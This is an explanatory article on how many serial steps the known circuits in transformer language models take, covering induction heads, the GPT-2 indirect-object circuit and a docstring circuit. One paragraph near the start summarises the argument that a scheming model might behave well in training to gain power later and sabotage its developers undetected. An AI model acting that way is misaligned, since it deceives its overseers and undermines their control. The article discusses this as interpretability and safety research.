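# How many serial steps the known circuits in language models take

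## What a serial stage is and how to count one

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts how it continues. Engineers design the training procedure, but training determines what the network computes, so researchers have to reconstruct that computation afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field that does this, mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. Researchers in this field identify circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text.

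Some components in a circuit work in parallel, while others depend on an earlier component's output and can only act after it. A circuit with many such dependencies in a row is deep, and one with few dependencies but many components at each step is wide and shallow. Whether the circuits that researchers have traced are deep or shallow depends a good deal on what counts as a step.

### The order of work inside a transformer

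Almost every current language model is a transformer. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable as the next token. One run from the input tokens to this prediction is a forward pass. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the circuit research, has 12 layers, and the larger GPT-3 has 96.

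*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a description of this architecture that later circuit work has mostly adopted. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. A layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the stream at any layer is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written. The stream does no processing of its own. Information stays in it until a later component cancels it, so layer 11 can use something that layer 1 wrote even if no layer in between used it. The stream also has so many dimensions that two components can write to separate parts of it and never affect each other. A component's layer is therefore weak evidence of its serial depth. A component in layer 9 runs after one in layer 2, but it may not use that component's output.

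Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, while an MLP transforms information at a single position. A head uses the residual stream to compute a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including it. The query encodes what to search for, and each key encodes what its position offers as a match. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that position and the more of its value the head copies. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head reads from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions but writes only to the current one. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and the model adds up their outputs. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each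 layer, 144 in all.

A head in layer 5 reads the residual stream as layer 4 left it. It can use anything that layers 1 to 4 wrote at its own position or an earlier one, but nothing from the other heads in layer 5 or from later layers. The MLP in layer 5 comes after that layer's heads and can use their output. The longest possible chain of components in one forward pass therefore has two links per layer, which makes 24 for GPT-2 small and 192 for GPT-3, however long the text is, because a longer text only adds positions that the model processes in parallel. The chain can continue only if the model writes out a token, which becomes input to the next forward pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls the longest computation possible without such readable intermediate steps a model's opaque serial depth.

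One argument in AI safety depends on the fact that a forward pass has a limited number of serial steps. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked whether training might produce models that behave well only as a way of gaining power later. Such a model has to do reasoning that other models can skip. It must work out that good behaviour in training serves its long-term goal, and it must keep checking whether the time has come to break away. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Where this reasoning happens inside the forward pass, it takes up steps that could have gone to the task, and training would to that extent select against it. Carlsmith illustrated this with a toy example in which a network has 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 serial steps. If the decision to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation.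 He guessed that this outweighs the advantage such models might gain from having simpler goals, which he put at 0.0001% of the parameters or less. But he also thought that both effects could be lost in the noise of training, and that the comparison changes if a model can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its ordinary work or store the conclusion for reuse. Counts from real circuits are one way to improve on the placeholder figures of ten and 10,000, since they indicate how much a single serial step accomplishes and how readily networks do separate work in parallel.

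### How one head feeds another

An earlier component can influence an attention head through any of the head's three inputs, and researchers call each kind of influence composition. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) defines each kind by what the earlier component's output changes: what the later head attends to (query composition), how a position matches incoming queries (key composition), or the information that the later head moves (value composition).

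Value composition is a special case in counting serial steps. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that when one head copies information from position 3 to position 7 and another copies the result from position 7 to position 12, the pair acts like a single head that copies from 3 to 12. They call this a virtual attention head, and it has its own attention pattern, the product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ of the two heads' patterns, and its own copying matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Query and key composition do not reduce in this way, because the earlier output changes where the later head attends, and the function that turns match scores into attention weights is not linear. The two heads in a value chain still have to run one after the other, but whether they count as two operations or one long copy depends on the measure of depth.

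The smallest circuit with two stages that do not reduce is the induction head. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate it with the name "Nathan", which GPT-2 splits into "N" and "athan". After a lone "N", the model divides its bets among common endings such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" it is much more confident of "athan". Two heads in different layers can produce this:

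1. At the position of the first "athan", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes a record into the residual stream there: the token before this one was "N".
2. In a later layer, at the final "N", the induction head forms a query for "N". The keys it compares this with now include the record, so the best match is the position of "athan" and not that of the first "N".
3. The induction head copies "athan" from that position, which raises the logit of "athan" as the next token.

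The heads connect through key composition. When the induction head attends from position $i$, its score for position $j$ contains a term $t_i^{\top} W\, t_{j-1}$, where $t$ stands for the tokens and $W$ is a matrix that yields a large number when its two tokens are the same. The previous-token head supplies the shift from $j$ to $j-1$. Without this head, the key at "athan" holds no information about what came before.

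*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the head can't pass this test by using memorised common continuations.

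Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. Induction therefore comes close to requiring two stages. The proof uses communication complexity, the theory of how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute something together.

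A stage count describes a particular trained model, and different models can solve versions of the same task in different numbers of stages. In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small does this with several heads in sequence. Adhikari trained tiny transformers without MLPs on a symbolic version with six names and two fixed word orders. A single head could only give the two names equal probability, but two heads in the same layer reached perfect accuracy. The output of one head roughly represents the sum of the two names, and the output of the other represents the correct name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name approximately cancels when the model adds them. Neither head uses the other's output, so together they count as one stage. The toy task is much easier than English,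 and these models learned nothing else, so the result does not show that GPT-2 small could manage with one stage. Adhikari suggests that broad pretraining may leave models with more complicated circuits than a task requires.

A stage is a component, or a group of components working in parallel, whose output a later component needs to do its job. Whether the later component needs that output is a causal question, which we can't answer by looking at a wiring diagram.

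### Testing that a connection is in use

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the forward pass as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and embeddings, the edges are the interactions between them, and a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The full graph is dense because every head can read from every head in an earlier layer through its query, key or value. GPT-2 small therefore has 28,512 possible connections between heads, most of which do little that matters for any one task. To test a proposed circuit, Wang and colleagues replace every attention head outside it with that head's average output over a reference set of prompts, then measure how much of the model's performance remains. They define a circuit's faithfulness as how close its performance is to the full model's.

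To find which components belong in the circuit, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an activation (a component's output during a run) with the same component's activation from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one MLP's output with its saved output from the Louvre run. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, this MLP carries information about which landmark the sentence names. They repeat this for every other component of interest. Both prompts are English sentences that state a landmark's location, so the method does not detect components that only track these shared features.

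The direction of a patch can hide a stage. The "clean" prompt elicits the behaviour and the "corrupted" prompt does not. Pasting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary, and pasting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and in the next layer a neuron responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't help while "Peace" remains corrupted. A researcher who only denoised one component at a time would therefore report one stage instead of two. Redundant components that work in parallel cause the reverse problem. If either of two heads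 is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, so a researcher who only used noising would miss both and underestimate the circuit's width.

Even a thorough sweep of this kind doesn't show the route by which a component affects the output. If patching component A changes the output, and so does patching a later component B, A might affect the output only through B. A might also affect it directly, while B reads A's signal and only boosts it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching doesn't distinguish these cases. The difference matters for a depth count because B is a necessary second step in the first case but optional in the second.

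Path patching tests one connection at a time. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, the researcher replaces a head's output with its value from another prompt, but only in the input to one chosen receiver, such as the logits or the queries of a later head. Everything after the receiver then runs as normal, and the researcher measures the change in the final prediction. The test therefore covers the whole route from the head through the receiver to the output. Wang and colleagues worked backwards, first finding the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on towards the tokens. Their "direct" paths may run through MLPs, though not through other heads. The resulting chain counts only heads, so if an MLP along the way performs a needed step, the true chain is longer.

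Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. Take a small network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$. Give each occurrence of the input its own label and this becomes

$$f_1(f_0(x_3)+x_2)+f_0(x_1)+x_0 .$$

The path labeled $x_0$ goes straight to the output, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each pass through one layer, and $x_3$ passes through both. A test of the claim that only certain paths matter feeds the real text to those paths and unrelated text to the rest, then measures how far the result departs from the original model's. The score, called the proportion explained, is 100% if the chosen paths reproduce the model's result on every example, and 0% if the claim does no better than assuming that none of the paths under study matter.

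They applied this to induction in a model with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no MLPs. In the textbook account, one previous-token head feeds the keys of the induction heads, and plain tokens supply everything else. This explained only 28.2% of the effect. Other first-layer heads also passed token information to the induction heads, and including them brought the figure to 48.6%. Matching on up to three recent tokens instead of one brought it to 55.2%. One of the two induction heads also raised the probability of any token that had appeared before, in proportion to how likely that token was to recur, and accounting for this brought the figure to 73.5%. Since the model has only two attention layers, none of these additions could make the circuit deeper, and nearly all of what the textbook account had left out was width.

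Every count based on patching shares the method's limits. The results hold for the prompts the researcher tried, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that path patching can reject a hypothesis but cannot prove one.

### Five measures

The simplest measure is layers spanned, the number of layers from the lowest one that contains a component of the circuit to the highest, inclusive. Computing it requires only a list of the circuit's components. It also limits the number of steps, since a chain of heads can't be longer than the number of layers it spans, and a chain that alternates heads and MLPs can be at most twice as long. But it includes layers in which nothing relevant happens, so it is a poor estimate of how many steps the circuit takes.

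The longest path is the number of components on the longest causally tested route from the tokens to the output. Of the five measures, it comes closest to counting how many things have to happen one after another. However, it counts weak links the same as strong ones, so a single marginal link can add a step. Testing two links separately can also mislead, because component X may send Y one piece of information while Y's effect on the output depends on another, so that no single signal travels the whole route. Patching X's input to Y and measuring the change in the final prediction guards against this.

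To count the functional stages in a path, we merge consecutive components that do the same job. If a head detects that a name is a repeat and three later heads only strengthen that signal, the path contains four components but one functional stage. This measure suits comparisons between a circuit and the algorithm it implements, and it avoids counting repetition as extra reasoning. It requires a judgement about what counts as the same job, and researchers could reasonably disagree, particularly over chains of value composition.

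Mean path length is the average number of connections from input to output across all the paths in a circuit, with each path weighted by its influence. In a network where each block adds to a shared stream, a signal can pass through any given block or skip it, so $n$ blocks in a row produce $2^n$ paths. For GPT-2 small, counting all the heads in a layer as one block and the MLP as another, that is about 16.8 million paths, and the typical one passes through 12 of the 24 blocks. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Veit and colleagues that in residual networks a small set of relatively shallow paths often contributes most of the effect. A mean far below 12 blocks would suggest that a model relies mainly on its short paths.

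Width is the number of components that work in parallel within a stage. These parallel components can account for much of a circuit's size. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification, for instance, fall into only seven groups with distinct roles. Width is easy to underestimate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that identical components decide by majority vote. Any set that contains a majority reproduces the output perfectly, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit would leave out the remaining components.

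### A worked example

An example circuit has an embedding E, two components X and Y, and an output. The output takes 0.5 of its input from E, 0.3 from X and 0.2 from Y. X takes all of its input from E. Y takes 0.6 from X and 0.4 from E. The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it.

| Path | Connections | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| E → output | 1 | 0.50 |
| E → X → output | 2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
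| E → Y → output | 2 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| E → X → Y → output | 3 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.12 |

Paths with one, two and three connections carry 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12 of the influence, so the mean path length is 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.38 + 3 × 0.12 = 1.62 connections. The longest path has three connections and runs through two components, X and Y. A path always has one more connection than it has components between the embedding and the output, which often causes off-by-one errors when comparing papers.

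A quicker way to get the same number is to walk backwards from the output, choosing each source with a probability equal to its share, and calculate the average number of steps to reach E. From X, the walk takes one step. From Y, it takes an average of 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 steps. From the output, it takes an average of 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.62 steps.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the general form. They work with attribution graphs, which map how readable features in a substitute model influence one another and the output on one prompt. They take the absolute value of every connection's strength and rescale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. The result is a matrix $A$ in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of node $i$'s input that comes from node $j$. With the nodes of the example in the order E, X, Y, output, it is

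$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0&0\\0.5&0.3&0.2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $A$ by itself chains connections together, so the entry $(A^{\ell})_{t,e}$ is the total influence of all paths with exactly $\ell$ connections from an embedding $e$ to the output $t$. In the example the bottom-left entries of $A$, $A^2$ and $A^3$ are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12. Because no node feeds back into an earlier one, every higher power is zero. The total influence over paths of all lengths is then a finite sum with a convenient closed form,

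$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I ,$$

and the mean path length is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,\sum_{e}(A^{\ell})_{t,e}}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e}(A^{\ell})_{t,e}} .$$

The denominator is 1 in the example but smaller in real graphs, because part of the influence starts at error nodes, which represent whatever the substitute model fails to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues measured averages of 2.3 or 3.7 connections, depending on the kind of substitute model.

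Small changes to the example can change some measures without changing others. If X is in layer 2 and Y is in layer 9 of a 12-layer model, the circuit spans eight layers, but its longest path still has only two components. If Y only amplifies what X wrote, there is one functional stage. Replacing X with ten heads that each supply a tenth of its output raises the width of that stage from one to ten and leaves the other four measures unchanged. If Y's share of the output falls from 0.2 to 0.01 and E's share rises by the same amount, the mean path length falls to 1.32, but the longest path does not change because Y still has some effect.

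The long paths can be necessary even when the mean is low. The 0.50 that reaches the output directly might only make names in general likely, while the 0.12 that travels through both X and Y determines which name the model outputs. Taking absolute values also makes the mean harder to interpret, because a path that makes the model's answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

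Two of the measures disagree about the induction head. Path patching shows two heads in a row, and the proof about one-layer transformers gives a strong reason to count both. An attribution graph like those Ameisen and colleagues build holds the attention patterns fixed and treats the heads as part of the connections between features. An induction circuit made of only two heads would therefore appear as a single connection from the earlier "athan" to the output. Its mean path length would be 1, the lowest possible value, because the previous-token head contributes only by determining where the induction head attends.

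## Indirect object identification: a chain of up to four attention heads

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". John is giving the drink, which leaves Mary as the recipient. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for it has become a standard example. The name that occurs twice is the subject, and S1 and S2 are its first and second occurrences. The other name is the indirect object (IO). END is the last token, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

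Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts they generated from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The indirect object's logit exceeded the subject's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it was higher in 99.3% of the prompts.

That percentage comes from comparing only the two names. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, had GPT-2 small continue 300 similar prompts and accepted only the correct name as the first word. The model succeeded on 79.7%. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The circuit explains only how the model chooses between the two names.

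### From the repeated name to the answer

A three-step algorithm solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small does roughly this with attention heads. A label such as 9.6 gives a head's layer and then its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so GPT-2 small's layers run from 0 to 11. The longest route to the answer passes through four heads:

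1. At "went", the token after S1, the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend one position back. They write a record that the preceding token was "John".
2. At S2, the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 look for a position that follows an earlier "John". The record from step 1 is part of the key at "went", so they attend there (key composition). An induction head would normally raise the logit of "went" as the next token, but here its output serves as a marker for the position of S1.
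3. At END, the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to S2 and copy the marker to the final position (value composition).
4. Also at END, the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 pick up the marker in their queries (query composition). It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

A shorter route runs through three heads in series. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend directly from S2 to S1 and output S1's position. The S-inhibition heads copy this position along with the output of the induction heads, and the name movers use both.

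To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the same subject but the IO and S1 had traded places, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The heads therefore pass on mainly the position, and to a lesser extent the name. Wang and colleagues then put altered position information into the induction and duplicate-token heads instead. The drop was at least 88% as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. This is good evidence for a chain, because the experiment follows one signal through three heads to the output instead of testing each link separately. They tested the remaining link by patching the path from the previous-token heads to the induction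 heads' keys, which also lowered the logit difference.

The model's errors fit this account. If the circuit works by detecting repetition, a second mention of the IO should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about the IO, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John hands something over. The model ranked the subject above the IO in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. An extra mention of the subject in the same place did not increase these errors.

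The longest path has four heads, while the duplicate-token route has three. A previous-token head and an induction head together find the earlier occurrence of the name, which a duplicate-token head does alone. If we count this as one step, both routes have three functional stages: detect the repeated name, pass on its position, and copy the other name.

The S-inhibition heads probably do more than carry a marker from S2 to END. Wang and colleagues found three earlier heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) that affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, and therefore where they attend. If the S-inhibition heads only carried the marker, each could be merged with the head before it, because the pair would act like one longer copy, as in any chain of value composition. That would leave three steps on the longer route and two on the shorter one.

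### Twenty-six heads for a few steps

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The last column of the table gives the logit difference when Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself with a whole class removed. With no class removed, the logit difference is 3.10.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | 1.31 |
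| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | token after S1 | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | one or both names | – |

The circuit spans all 12 layers, although its longest path has only four heads. Removing either the duplicate-token heads or the induction heads reduces the isolated circuit's logit difference by more than two thirds, so the circuit relies on both routes at once. The drop might be smaller in the full model, because heads outside the circuit could compensate.

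Removing all three name movers from the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. Wang and colleagues repeated their search on the model without them and found eight backup name movers that wrote the answer in their place. In the intact model, four of the eight already behave much like name movers. The other four vary more. For example, two attend equally to both names, and one mostly copies the subject.

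To test whether a stage is necessary, we have to remove every head that can perform it, including heads that seem unimportant until the others are removed. Removing only the three name movers would wrongly suggest that the last step hardly matters.

The two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name, account for 39% of the compensation, according to *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, this head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", and 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary". Without the name movers there is less to suppress, so the negative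 heads lower that logit by less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether the backup heads switch on when the name movers are damaged. Instead of deleting the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, they moved it in steps from its normal value towards its value on the same sentence with the names exchanged. At each step they measured how much each of the circuit's ten heads in layers 10 and 11 contributed to the answer. If a head switches on, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. For seven of the ten heads, the contribution instead changed along a straight line. All seven were already counteracting the name movers in the undamaged model, and weakening the name movers only gave them less to counteract.

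Some heads at the end of the circuit influence others there, which complicates the count. The seven heads that respond to 9.6 and 9.9 include name mover 10.0 and head 10.7, whose response is about seven times as strong as any other. Head 11.10 followed a straight line only once Ahmad and colleagues also controlled 10.7, which indicates that the name movers influence 11.10 largely through 10.7. Together, these links form a chain of six heads: previous-token, induction, S-inhibition, name mover, 10.7 and 11.10.

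Four is still the better count of the steps the model takes to produce "Mary", because the last two heads of the longer chain only reduce its confidence in that answer. These experiments also tested the later links separately from the earlier ones, so they don't establish that a single signal travels through all six heads. But a count of every head that affects the final logits should start from six.

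### Gaps in the account

The 26-head circuit's logit difference of 3.10 is 87% of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head version, which left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the weaker heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

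Completeness is a stricter test. If the circuit $C$ contains everything in the model $M$ that matters for the task, then removing the same set of heads $K$ from both should affect them equally. With $F$ as the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)| .$$

Wang and colleagues got low scores when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. They then used a greedy search, which adds heads to $K$ one at a time to make the score as large as possible, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found mix heads from several classes. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and it is hard to say what these heads have in common.

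The full model must therefore contain something relevant that the circuit lacks. It could be more spare heads, in which case the circuit has more than 26 heads but is no deeper. It could also be another route, and the score doesn't indicate how long that route would be. The longest route to the answer that Wang and colleagues found has four heads, but they didn't rule out a longer one.

The missing MLPs are a bigger gap. Wang and colleagues confined the circuit to attention heads because only these move information between positions. When they removed the first MLP, the model preferred the subject to the indirect object. Removing any one of the other eleven made little difference, but removing all eleven at once brought the logit difference down to −1.1.

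The first MLP probably belongs at the start of every path. McDougall and colleagues treated its output as the model's effective embedding of each token, which would make the longest path at least five components long. The role of the other eleven MLPs is less clear. They may be interchangeable in performing a step that the task needs. Or replacing all eleven with their averages may disrupt the heads so badly that almost any task would fail. Path patching can't distinguish these explanations here, because the patched signals could pass through MLPs between heads.

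### Does the task need this depth?

Removing the S-inhibition heads from the isolated circuit leaves a logit difference of only 0.24, so GPT-2 small's method depends on that step. Another model might not need it. Adhikari trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task, and they solve that version perfectly with two heads in one layer, which is a single stage.

Adhikari also trained a model with the same number of heads arranged in two layers. It learned a two-stage solution, although it could have used the two heads independently, like the one-layer model. When Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. The same subtraction reduced accuracy by about 93% for the values and about 27% for the keys. The original 2025 version describes the connection as mainly query and value composition, while the July 2026 version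 describes it as mainly query-key. Under either description, the model used a second layer on a task that one layer can solve, so a deep circuit is weak evidence that a task requires depth.

But the one-layer solution may work only because the symbolic task is so simple. Only 60 sequences are possible, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle a sequence it had never seen. The names always occupy the same three positions, so a model can learn to add the names in the first two and subtract the one in the third, without detecting that anything repeats. When Adhikari trained the same architecture without information about position, accuracy dropped to about 70%.

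GPT-2 small can't rely on fixed positions, because names can appear anywhere in a text. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences with longer openings, which moves every name later but keeps S1 and S2 the same distance apart. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The marker seems to encode how far back S1 is rather than its absolute position.

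Some of the heads in GPT-2 small's chain also did not develop specifically for this task. Its previous-token and induction heads do the same jobs on sequences of random tokens, so the model would have them even if its training data had no sentences like the one about Mary and John. Training may have combined such existing heads into a longer chain than the task needs. Showing this would require a shallower model that handles the English sentences, with varied wording and unfamiliar combinations of names.

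Models with GPT-2 small's own architecture are a fairer comparison than a toy model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-2 small and five such models that differ from one another only in random seed. All six preferred the right name between 98.9% and 99.8% of the time. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from another prompt, reliably changed the answer to match that prompt. This set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. Under a stricter threshold, the size of one model's set went from two to three and back during the second half of its training.

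This measures the circuit's width at its narrowest point, so it doesn't show whether the five models have shorter chains. It does show that models with the same architecture and accuracy can have different circuits.

### The same steps in larger models and other tasks

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, twice as many as GPT-2 Small, so it could fit a chain twice as long. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching on GPT-2 Medium and found the same sequence. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 pass this information to mover heads in later layers, and the mover heads copy the other name. The steps are spread over more layers, but there is no new kind of step.

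The main difference is the negative mover head. In GPT-2 Medium, this head helps by attending to S2 and lowering the subject's logit, and it has a larger direct effect on the answer than any other head. Its queries come mostly from heads that the other movers don't rely on. Merullo and colleagues found no clear pattern in what two of the three main heads supplying those queries attend to. This branch may be longer than the part of the circuit they explained.

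*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The experiments remove a small number of directions from the activations at S2, at END, or at both, and measure how well the model can still tell the names apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In GPT-2 small, removal at S2 alone lowered the score to 0.52, which fits a chain in which the information about the repeated name has to pass through S2. In the other five models, removal at S2 alone left the score between 0.76 and 0.88, and only removal at both positions lowered it to 0.55 or less. The information in those models may have a route that avoids S2, but the removal may also have been incomplete. When the experiments removed more directions, removal at S2 alone was also enough in GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, but not in GPT-2 Large or LLaMA-3.1.

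A model can also use other parts when the sentence changes slightly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested four circuits from prompts with two people on other forms of the task in Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the circuits scored 0.90 to 1.02 on passive sentences, but only 0.56 to 0.67 on sentences with three people. A 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, summarised in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), found that the original circuit is reused when the prompt changes, but with extra connections feeding into it.

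The steps also appear in tasks that don't involve names. Merullo and colleagues tested GPT-2 Medium on Colored Objects, where a prompt lists three objects with their colours and then asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 (78%) also belong to the model's IOI circuit. The chain has the same number of functional stages. Duplicate-token and induction heads find the earlier mention of the object, "content gatherer" heads bring that information to the final position, and the mover heads copy a colour. The content gatherers replace the inhibition heads and direct the movers towards the right word, whereas inhibition heads direct them away from the wrong one.

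Circuits for other tasks can overlap less with the IOI circuit. Only 3 of the 18 components that GPT-2 Medium uses to complete a range of years with a later year also appear in its IOI circuit, and all three are induction heads, which are useful for many tasks.

GPT-2 Medium always answers Colored Objects prompts with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so don't steer the mover heads toward the right one. When Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to those colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. Because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, the experiment shows that the later steps work when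 they get the right input, but not that the model could have produced that input itself.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium come too early to use what the content gatherers find. The content gatherers sit mainly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads sit in layers 12 and 13. The information about which object the question concerns may therefore not be complete when the inhibition heads need it, and they can't run again later in the same forward pass. If they are right, the model has the heads for a longer chain, but their placement prevents it. Merullo and colleagues did not test this directly. One way to do so would be to run the model's middle layers twice and see whether the inhibition heads then find the wrong colours without help.

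## Docstring completion: a circuit that fills a four-layer model

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, traced a circuit in a toy language model that Neel Nanda trained on English and Python code. The model has no MLPs, which in GPT-2 small may carry out extra steps that the known IOI circuit leaves out. It has four layers of eight attention heads, so no chain in it can contain more than four heads, even if the researchers missed part of the circuit.

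The researchers chose the task because it seemed to need depth. They searched a set of code for places where the four-layer model did much better than a similar three-layer one, and docstrings were the clearest case. A docstring is the description at the top of a Python function. In one common style, it lists the function's arguments (its named inputs) in the order of the definition, each on a line that starts with ":param" and the argument's name. If a function has the arguments "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has covered "load" and "size", the next ":param" should be followed by "files". The four-layer model gets this right about 75% of the time, while the three-layer model can't do the task.

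### Isolating one method

A model could get "files" in several ways. It could find the argument in the previous docstring line and output the one that follows it in the definition. It could count lines and output the third argument on the third line. Or it could suppress names that have already appeared twice and output one of the others, much like the IOI circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak were quite certain that the model uses both of the first two methods, though either would be enough. A brief check suggested that line counting is less robust.

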